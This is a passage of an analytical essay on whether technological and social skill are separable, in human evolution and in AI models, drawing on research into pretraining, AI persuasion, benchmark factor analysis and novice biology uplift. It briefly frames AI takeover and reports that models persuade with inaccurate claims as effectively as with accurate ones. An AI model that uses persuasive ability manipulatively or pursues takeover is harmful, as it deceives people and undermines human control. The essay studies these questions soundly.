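The ecological environment still determined who lived and who died, but, as Sterelny puts it, "it does not select on its own". A fall from a cliff is an ecological misfortune, but whether it kills a hunter may depend on whether anyone brings food while the leg heals. People faced predators and bad seasons together, with tools, information and misinformation they had got from others.

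Reader and colleagues also write that social and ecological problems may be inseparable, because an animal that finds a new way to get food does so among competitors who may take it. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* argues that explanations based on hunting or climate are unsatisfying and that those linking social problem-solving with ecological conditions are better, though it says that pressures unique enough to the human lineage have been hard to identify.

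Sterelny's account is a good reason to doubt that anyone could divide human intelligence between social and ecological causes. If both kinds of pressure acted together on the same hunters, their contributions can't be separated. But the account concerns the pressures that shaped human abilities, and combined pressures could have produced quite distinct abilities, just as one school can teach a child both to swim and to read.

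Alexandra Rosati (2017), in *Foraging Cognition*, defends treating them separately. She argues that ecology and social life shape different parts of the mind. Her evidence comes mainly from comparisons of closely related primates. In one experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos watched people hide food at ten places in a large outdoor area, then searched for it after a delay. The chimpanzees remembered the places more accurately. In other tests, they were more willing to wait for a larger reward and to gamble on getting a better one. Rosati links these differences to diet, since chimpanzees rely more than bonobos on fruit that grows in scattered patches and travel further between them.

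This comparison does not cleanly separate ecology from social life. Rosati stresses that chimpanzees and bonobos share the same basic social structure, but she also reports that chimpanzees are more aggressive and bonobos more tolerant, and that an influential hypothesis attributes this difference to their food supply. Sterelny could cite the two species as an example of ecology and social life changing together.

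Her other evidence avoids some of this problem. In a comparison of 13 primate species, those that range over larger areas were more patient, while measures of social complexity did not predict patience. (Species with larger ranges also tend to have larger bodies, which could explain the result.) Among lemurs, a species that lives almost entirely on fruit did better on three tests of spatial memory than one that eats leaves. But these tests all involve food. In *Adaptable individuals and innovative lineages*, Sterelny complains that researchers who study animal innovation nearly always set such tasks and rarely consider the invention of social tools. If they looked as hard for social inventions as for new ways of feeding, the two might turn out to be more closely connected.

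Rosati's review describes a study that tested children and chimpanzees on a range of tasks and looked for factors, meaning groups of tasks on which the same individuals tend to do well. The children's results fell into three groups, for spatial, physical and social problems. The chimpanzees showed only the spatial one. If technical and social skill were a single ability in humans, we would expect the children's physical and social results to rise and fall together. They didn't do so closely enough to form one group, even though every child had presumably learned a great deal about both objects and people from adults.

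Despite this challenge to the social explanation, Rosati regards the two hypotheses as complementary, with each explaining some abilities better than others. Her view is compatible with most of what Sterelny argues if he is describing how the abilities arose and she is describing how they are organised now.

### Cases where the routes come apart

If technology and cooperation were the same route, neither would occur without the other. Ants seem to cooperate without socially learned technology. Leafcutter ants live in colonies that can have millions of members, divide up the work, and grow fungus for food on the leaves they collect. This method evolved, and no colony has improved it by teaching. Reader and colleagues write that innovations that build on one another are non-existent among animals other than humans. That may be too strong for a few species, but ants are unlikely to be an exception.

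Ants show that cooperation on a huge scale doesn't produce cumulative technology by itself. Someone who thinks technology and cooperation are the same route can object that insect colonies lack the flexibility that Harari emphasises. Perhaps any animal that cooperated flexibly and in large numbers would also start to accumulate technology. The objection is reasonable, but it makes flexible cooperation a cause of technology, so the two are still distinct.

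By contrast, the hunter with the rifle can overpower a bear without anyone else's help while the cartridges last, even though the rifle itself depended on contributions from thousands of people.

The hunter still depends on a cooperating society for cartridges and will have to go back for more. This limits what the case can show, because a lone hunter is not a model for how humans as a species control land. But someone can do a lot before needing new supplies. Whether the supplies are enough depends on how many cartridges there are and how much the hunter wants to do with them.

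Neither case varies one factor while holding everything else the same. Harari's imaginary battle between 1,000 humans and 1,000 chimpanzees could do this if it were fought four times. The humans would have spears in two of the battles and be unarmed in the other two. In one battle of each pair, they would be strangers with no common language and no time to organise. The four results would fill in a table like the one above. This experiment is easy to describe, even though nobody will run it, which suggests that technology and cooperation are separable in at least one sense.

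### Cooperation with whom?

An argument that links technology to cooperation within a group doesn't automatically link it to skill in dealing with outsiders. It can seem to, because people use the word "social" for both.

Research on the evolution of intelligence has had a similar problem. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey wrote about the importance of social learning in his original paper on the social function of intellect. Later researchers shifted the emphasis to managing relationships and "Machiavellian" scheming. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* therefore distinguishes two versions of the social brain hypothesis. In the Machiavellian version, large groups favoured individuals who could keep track of others and exploit that knowledge. In the other, people evolved the ability to understand minds because it helped them learn from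 one another.

Both versions mostly concern life inside a group. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, argue that researchers have overlooked members of the same species who belong to other groups, or to none. These outsiders compete for food and territory, but they can also offer opportunities. Ashton and colleagues suggest that dealing with them favours what they call "Napoleonic" intelligence. The proposal still needs testing. If it is correct, dealing with outsiders makes demands beyond those of living among familiar companions.

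When its terms keep fixed meanings, the single-route argument shows only that the technological route depended on social learning, since people acquired their technology partly by learning from one another. It doesn't establish that they cooperated with outsiders. For example, a boy may learn to make arrows from his uncle without learning how to make peace with the people in the next valley.

Power over other people may still require social skill. An army with much better weapons can capture a town without persuading anyone in it, but afterwards it will want food, guides and somebody to run the waterworks, and the inhabitants can refuse, lie or work slowly. The army can threaten them, but making a threat that people believe is a form of bargaining. These are good reasons to expect social skill to matter when a group deals with human outsiders. They depend on what the outsiders can offer or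 withhold, so they would hold even if each soldier had invented his own weapon without learning from anyone else.

A defender could answer that cooperation inside a group trains people for dealing with outsiders. In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Sterelny describes how this might have happened. Early humans who acted together could build things and defend territory that none of them could manage alone. But anyone who shared the benefits without doing a share of the work came out ahead, so the others had to watch for cheats. This favoured intelligence, which in turn made companions harder to monitor. People who had been through this arms race would presumably also be good at spotting liars from other groups and at lying to outsiders themselves.

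This is a plausible account of why humans are good both with tools and at handling people. It traces both technology and social skill to groups whose members needed one another's work but couldn't entirely trust one another. But someone could learn metallurgy from the books those people wrote without ever having to detect cheating.

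## What do AI systems learn from human writing, and what is missing from it?

A language model in pretraining has to predict novels as well as metallurgy texts, whereas a person can learn metallurgy from books without reading novels. If people had to learn both engineering and social life from one another, a model would seem to learn both through pretraining. How much it learns depends on what people wrote down and what a model can pick up by predicting that text.

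### What prediction rewards

Developers break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the one that actually does, its penalty is:

penalty = −ln p

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training then adjusts the model slightly to lower its loss on the same text, and repeats this over the whole collection.

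The formula does not refer to any subject matter, so learning about machines and learning about people lower the penalty in the same way. If a repair manual describes a pump that runs without moving any water, and then tells the reader what to check, a model that has picked up how pumps fail will make a better guess at the next few words. If a man in a novel owes money, hears a knock, and tells his daughter to say that he is "out", it helps in predicting that last word to have picked up what the man wants his visitor to believe.

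Models don't necessarily learn both equally well, though. The penalty for wrong predictions is added up over all the text, so subjects that people write about constantly count for more. Even critics of the talk about AI agents accept that models learn a great deal this way. But *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Sahin, in an essay on language models and cultural evolution, adds that the data come predominantly from mainstream Western and English-language sources. A BaYaka plant remedy that nobody has written about would not be in the data at all.

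### Comparison with an apprentice

A model in pretraining gets only what somebody thought worth writing down. It doesn't see the master's hands, the colour of the hot iron or the pieces that end up in the scrap heap, as an apprentice blacksmith does. However, it learns from the writing of far more masters than any apprentice could visit.

The apprentice also learns by using the hammer. A wrong blow cracks the iron, and the master may explain why. Pretraining corrects a model only by comparing its guess with the text. If a book gives the wrong temperature for hardening steel, a model that predicts the right one is penalized. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe this as a contrast between transmission and truth. A process can pass on beliefs faithfully without checking them against the world.

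The contrast is slightly overstated, because writing also records other people's corrections. In a typical forum thread, someone posts a program that doesn't work, someone else suggests a change, and the first person reports whether it helped. Developers also correct models after pretraining by paying large numbers of people to rate answers and by using reinforcement learning.

Still, pretraining leaves out much of Sterelny's hybrid learning. The model gets a great deal of what people can teach, but it gets what a learner would find out by working with the material only as far as somebody has described it.

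### Models as cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, not with intelligent agents. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, without any of them needing to understand the whole economy. Similarly, a language model summarises a huge body of writing, losing some of the detail, and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

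Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another through outward forms such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations. He sees language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi again reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with their own motives.

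If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which ability an AI system would need for a takeover. An AI system would be like a library, which has no wants of its own, so the concern might instead be who owns it.

The account of where models get their know-how is convincing, but it doesn't establish what models can do with it. A schoolteacher is a means of passing on culture but also an agent. Farrell and his co-authors accept that artificial systems could one day investigate the world as humans do, since brains manage it, but they wrote in 2025 that all such systems were very far from doing so. Their argument therefore rests partly on the empirical claim that large models pass on what people have discovered and don't discover new things themselves.

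### Can models only imitate?

Yiu and colleagues tested this claim in 2023. They asked children, adults and language models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, someone needs to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is the object most obviously associated with coffee, but the plant pot would work as a sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. The language models were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing a substitute.

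That gap closed quickly. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems of this kind, each with a second misleading option, and gave them to 100 people and two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 did far worse than the people. GPT-4o, when told to assess each object separately before choosing, got 85% right, less than one percentage point below the human average. Choosing from a list is a long way from making a tool, but the earlier tests that models failed had the same limitation.

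Yiu and colleagues also reported that models struggled to work out an unfamiliar machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, which Yiu and Gopnik helped to run. There are four objects, and the player can test any combination. In some games any one of the special objects switches the machine on, and in others all of them have to be on it together. There are 16 possible sets of special objects and two possible rules, so the player starts with 32 hypotheses.

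GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 games where the machine needed only one object, and in 22 of 24 where it needed all of them. Among adults who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 succeeded at the easier version and 34 of 51 at the harder one. Other models did much worse, and one solved only 1 of the 24 harder games. GPT-5 needed slightly fewer tests than the average successful adult. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best human players needed fewer tests than GPT-5, but they selected those players for their success.

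The strongest models, at least, no longer show most of the failures that supported the imitation claim in 2023. Defenders of the claim could fairly say that those failures were on toy problems and that innovation means discovering something nobody knew. Mathematics is a harder test of whether models can do that.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a website listing the many hundreds of problems that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it was retrieval, as we would expect on the cultural view.

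The results of 2026 are different. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that were still open in August. Bloom picked them as the most difficult and interesting that remained, and each had to be worth a paper in a good journal if a human solved it. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no help from people.

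Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. With repeated attempts and bigger budgets, Astra solved five, but this cost over $220,000 in computing, and 172 attempts at other problems failed. The Lean requirement may make models look weaker than they are. An earlier AI proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because people had to formalise a deep result it relied on.

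One of Astra's five solutions concerns a question that goes back to 1931. Take a set of n whole numbers and add up every possible selection from it. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two selections have the same total. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, N, can be. Repeated doubling gives N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best construction before Astra got down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős believed that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong, because for any fraction ε, however small, there is a set with:

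N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, checked such proofs with Comparator, a separate program that the organisation behind Lean maintains. It confirms that a submission proves exactly the stated problem and uses no extra assumptions. Bloom reviewed the formal statements that Epoch had produced for the test, and the other statements came from a public library. Epoch's five solutions have therefore passed a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's claims. Mathematicians have yet to work out how significant the ideas in these solutions are, and Bloom describes his own summaries as placeholders.

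The evidence for many later results is less uniform. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, so those results still need to be checked.

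Even the five checked solutions are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only imitate. Nobody had solved these problems, so Astra can't have copied a solution. It may have combined known techniques in a new way, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it is hard to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones. But human inventors also work largely by combining what others have found, so combining known techniques is no reason to deny that a model has innovated. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

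A narrower version of the claim is still consistent with the Erdős results. Yiu and colleagues said that innovation needs contact with something outside the text, and Astra had that because it could write and run programs and use Lean to check whether a proof worked. It had probably also had a good deal of reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that a system which starts from human writing can make discoveries in a field where a computer can check answers quickly and reliably, but not that predicting human writing is enough for discovery. Bloom also chose the questions, so his and Adamczewski's test doesn't measure the ability to find the right question, which they point out is often the harder part of research.

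### What nobody wrote down

Mathematicians try to put everything that matters into the proof, but in most crafts some of what matters goes unwritten. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. For instance, we recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. People usually pass on this tacit knowledge, which includes some of what a smelter knows, by working alongside others.

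In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins visited British physics laboratories where scientists were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from Canada. Journals had published the design, but he met nobody who had built a working laser from published information alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who already had one, and some who had such contact still failed.

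Collins later studied a dispute over measurements of sapphire. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted a material that keeps vibrating for a long time after a tap, a property they express as a quality factor, Q. A Moscow group had reported very high values for sapphire, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match them. A Glasgow team did so in 1999, after it and the Moscow group had spent time in each other's laboratories. Much of the skill lay in hanging the crystal so that the support didn't absorb its vibrations, including knowing which thread to use and how to grease it.

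Some of this know-how could have been written down. Collins listed several reasons why know-how fails to get into print. Scientists may keep a trick to themselves, or leave it out because they don't realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Some things are easy to show but hard to describe. Sometimes people do the right thing without knowing that it matters, so they can't mention it. A model could learn a secret trick once somebody published it, but reading more wouldn't teach it a detail that nobody had noticed.

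Pretraining passes on human skills unevenly. As a rule, writing probably preserves more of what people do with words than of what they do with their hands. Bargaining by email takes place entirely in writing, so a model can train on thousands of complete examples, whereas smelting iron leaves behind at most a written description. There are exceptions on both sides, since parts of social life go unwritten, including tone of voice and trust built up over years, and one branch of engineering, software, consists almost entirely of text.

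### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 experiment on whether AI help could make up for missing hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks, without a teacher or written procedures. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for the steps of making a virus.

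In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

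The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect of these models on these beginners, though it can rule out a dramatic one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the sequence. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Tacit knowledge is one possible explanation for the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey things like sterile technique better than text does. But on one task the models gave people wrong answers about which materials to use, which is a failure of ordinary written knowledge. Some skills that people call tacit may also take only a video and a few weeks of practice to learn. Experts thought of growing cells as a skill that beginners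 learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned it without a mentor or AI.

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the effect was small. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about materials, and people are getting better at using models, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In mathematics, for example, Astra was the only one of Epoch's five models to solve any of the Erdős problems. Other obstacles would remain even if a model's advice were perfect. A beginner may not notice that the cells look unhealthy, and so never ask about them. The trial also tested only beginners using a chatbot, so it provides very little evidence about experts using one, or about a system that runs the equipment itself.

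### Video, robots and work inside firms

If demonstrations convey what text leaves out, developers could train models on video. This should help with know-how that is easy to show but hard to describe, such as what a healthy dish of cells looks like. It would help less with know-how such as how hard to strike with a hammer, because a camera doesn't record force.

People may also learn less by watching than by doing. Samiei and colleagues paired each person who chose their own tests with another who only watched those tests and their outcomes. In the harder version of the task, 69% of those who chose tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. People seem to learn best when they see what their own action does. This may not be true of models, since Samiei and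 colleagues found that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

Robots could supply information that video can't. A robot that handles samples can record how hard it gripped, how fast it moved and whether the experiment worked. With enough trials, a system could learn a detail like the grease on the sapphire thread even if nobody had noticed it. But somebody has to build the robots, and physical experiments take time. Lean checks a proof as soon as a model submits it, while the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study needed weeks to find out whether they had kept their cells alive. A model that learns from a laboratory will therefore get far fewer corrections in a month than one that learns from a proof checker.

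AI systems working inside firms would have access to much that never reaches the public web, such as fault reports, failed designs and engineers' arguments about them. This could close the part of the gap that exists because companies keep their methods private. A model could also learn when its advice failed, if the firm recorded the results. The factory know-how that Katja Grace points to is harder to collect, because much of it is in workers' habits. For example, when an operator adjusts a machine by its sound, nothing about it is written in the files. The firm would have to realise that the sound was worth recording and install a microphone.

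## Can an AI system have engineering skill without social skill?

A language model learns engineering and social skills from the same body of text and through the same kind of correction, so it is natural to expect the two to develop together and be hard to separate afterwards. That expectation would be wrong if some models were good at engineering but bad with people, if developers could improve one skill without changing the other, or if someone built a system with one skill and none of the other. There is evidence on all three possibilities, but most of it is indirect, because hardly any comes from research designed to compare engineering with social skill.

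### Models that code and persuade

The general-purpose models that people use to write software can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

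To find good human opponents, the researchers ran a persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

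| Human persuaders | How far they moved people's ratings, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

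(The lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, so that row adds up to a slightly different total.)

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

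Much of the AI advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how much a persuader changed people's views. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

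This makes the result harder to interpret, because knowing a lot of facts and writing them down quickly helps with engineering as well as with arguing about housing policy, and it isn't quite what people usually mean by social skill. The experiments didn't involve bargaining, long acquaintance, or anyone with a strong reason to resist. The effects also faded: the AI effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after 5 to 10 months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Still, a model that matches coached debating champions at their own speed can't be bad at persuasion.

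The experiments show that one system can have both engineering skill and social skill, but they don't show that either skill requires the other.

### Do the two abilities vary together?

If a single underlying ability produced both engineering skill and social skill, the best models at one should also be the best at the other. Researchers look for patterns of this kind with factor analysis, the method behind the groups of tasks in the study of children and chimpanzees that Rosati reviewed. It treats a model's score on a test as partly due to hidden factors that several tests share and partly due to something peculiar to that test. If there is only one shared factor, the correlation between tests a and b is:

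r = λₐ × λ_b

Here λ is a test's loading, which measures how strongly its scores reflect the factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 would correlate at 0.81.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. For the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests, the average correlation between tests was 0.79, and a standard rule for counting factors gave only one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds one dominant factor, which accounts for 75% of the total variation across 156 models and ten tests. However, both papers use scores from the same organisation's testing, so the second is not much of an independent check on the first.

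These figures give only limited support for a single general ability, because none of Zhu's twelve tests measures persuasion or the understanding of other minds. The tests cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid professional work. The closest to a social test is τ²-Bench, which measures how well a model handles a task in conversation. When Zhu extracted three factors and allowed for release dates, four work-related tests shared a factor, and τ²-Bench had the weakest link to it. Its loading was 0.50, but the plausible range of 0.10 to 0.78 is too wide to support a conclusion.

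Progress over time also inflates the correlations. In a school with pupils of all ages, taller children tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at most tasks because developers have worked on improving most of them. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu removed the trend, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true fall could be zero.

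The dominant factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied a closely related method to four tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The main component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers started to sell models that reason at length before they answer. The later group had only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. If it is real, even mathematics and general knowledge are becoming less correlated, and there is less reason to assume that social skill improves with either.

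Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, one of which they call social and ethical judgment. But the task most closely tied to that factor, which uses online comments, has a loading of only 0.38, and the second most closely tied is a general-knowledge exam. Language models also proposed the factor names, so the label is not enough to conclude that models have a separate social ability.

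If someone added good social tests to a leaderboard and found that they correlated with coding at 0.79, like the other tests, coding scores would account for about 62% of the variation in social scores (0.79 squared). Some models could still be much better at one than the other. Lewontin's objection would also apply, because the correlation depends on which models happen to exist. Most developers pretrain on similar collections of text and then train for conversation as well as for mathematics and code, so a leaderboard of their models can't show what a model trained without novels would be like.

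*AGC-Bench* (2026) suggests a better test. It measured creativity in 83 models across six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. It then removed what fluid reasoning could predict, and a single factor still explained 76.8%. Researchers could do the same for persuasion, bargaining and lie detection by removing what mathematics and coding scores predict and checking whether scores on the social tests still correlate.

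Social skill may itself be several skills, which an AI system could have to different degrees. *PerSo* (2026) distinguishes a cognitive side of social intelligence from a behavioural side, roughly understanding a persuasion scenario and acting in it. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but the ranking of some pairs of models reversed between the two tasks. In *SI-Bench* (2025), which uses 2,221 real dialogues from a social networking app, some leading models beat a human expert on the quality of their process but wrote worse final replies.

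### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, had great technical skill at Go and no social skill. An earlier version had learned partly from the moves of expert human players. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and let it play against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead and choose better moves. The network then learned to predict the search program's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had beaten a champion.

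The program had no language, so it couldn't persuade, lie or strike a deal. It played Go against itself, and the game involves no negotiation.

Like nearly every complicated tool, AlphaGo Zero still depended on human culture. People invented Go, wrote the learning algorithm, built the computers and decided to reward winning. But they gave it only the rules of the game and none of their ability to deal with one another. Anyone who argues that technical skill brings social skill with it, because both come from human culture, has to explain why AlphaGo Zero has no social skill.

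The best reply is that engineering is harder to simulate and to score than Go. The rules of Go are short and complete, so a computer can play any number of games without error. To learn bridge-building in the same way, a program would need an accurate simulation of steel, wind and corrosion, much of which would come from human physicists. It would also need a definition of a good bridge, which depends on what people want to drive across it and how much they will pay. The program wouldn't need social skill for any of this, but it would inherit far more from people than AlphaGo Zero did, and somebody would have to understand the customers.

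### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers now use a similar method on language models. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning to copy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the rewards came from a program that compared the model's answer with the correct one or ran the model's code, and also checked that the response had the right format.

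The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason well from rewards for correct answers, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's writing was hard to read and mixed languages. To make the model called R1, the developers added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, more training on writing, and a further round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

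R1-Zero only partly separates technical skill from social skill. Its prose was unreadable, but it presumably kept much of what its base model had learned about people. Its technical skill also depended on human culture much more than AlphaGo Zero's did, because it started from a pretrained base, used human notation and programming languages, and was trained with rewards that people had designed.

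Developers favour mathematics and code for this kind of training because a program can check an answer in seconds. Testing whether a model has persuaded someone normally involves human participants. Simulated people would cost less, but the model might learn to persuade only the simulation. Developers therefore have an economic reason to push technical skill ahead of social skill, even if pretraining supplies both.

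Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested whether reasoning models are also better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three tests. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored higher than its non-reasoning model, V3, on a test that covers many kinds of mental state (80% to 76%), but lower on a test based on conversations (75% to 78%) and much lower on stories with deceptive characters and beliefs about beliefs (55% to 69%). Results for the other families were also mixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on the deception stories at its minimum reasoning setting and 69% at its maximum.

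Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully transfer to social reasoning, but a limit on response length may explain some of their results. Where they could, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, and R1's mistakes on the deception stories cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. In some of these cases, the model may have run out of room before it could answer. That would also help explain why one small model's score rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The models they tested came out in 2024 or 2025. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes instead that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks.

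Evidence from games and other interactions is closer to the view of Gong and colleagues. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither greater size nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve their strategic behaviour towards others. *SocialArena* (2026) describes current models' level of social intelligence as an open question, which seems fair.

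### Does improving one ability damage the other?

Training a model intensively on one subject could make it worse at others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one pretrained model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer.

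| | Mathematics (average score) | Conversation, instructions and other non-reasoning tasks (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Imitation more than halved its scores on the non-reasoning tasks, while reinforcement learning raised them somewhat. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 existing models. They didn't test persuasion or theory of mind, but they did test conversational question answering and instruction following, which are at least closer to social skill than algebra is. A developer who wanted a model with mathematical skill but little social skill could apparently get partway there through imitation. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings less and seems to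 preserve most of what the model learned in pretraining.

Other researchers have tried the reverse and trained small models on theory-of-mind stories. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reached 84.5% on a set of these stories, ahead of the much larger GPT-4o at 69%. Its scores on school mathematics did not change. If the model had really become better at understanding people, this would be a case of social skill improving without any change in mathematical skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it had, because the gains in a similar experiment were narrow and brittle. A model trained on simpler stories did best on harder ones, which suggests that it had found a pattern in how the stories were constructed.

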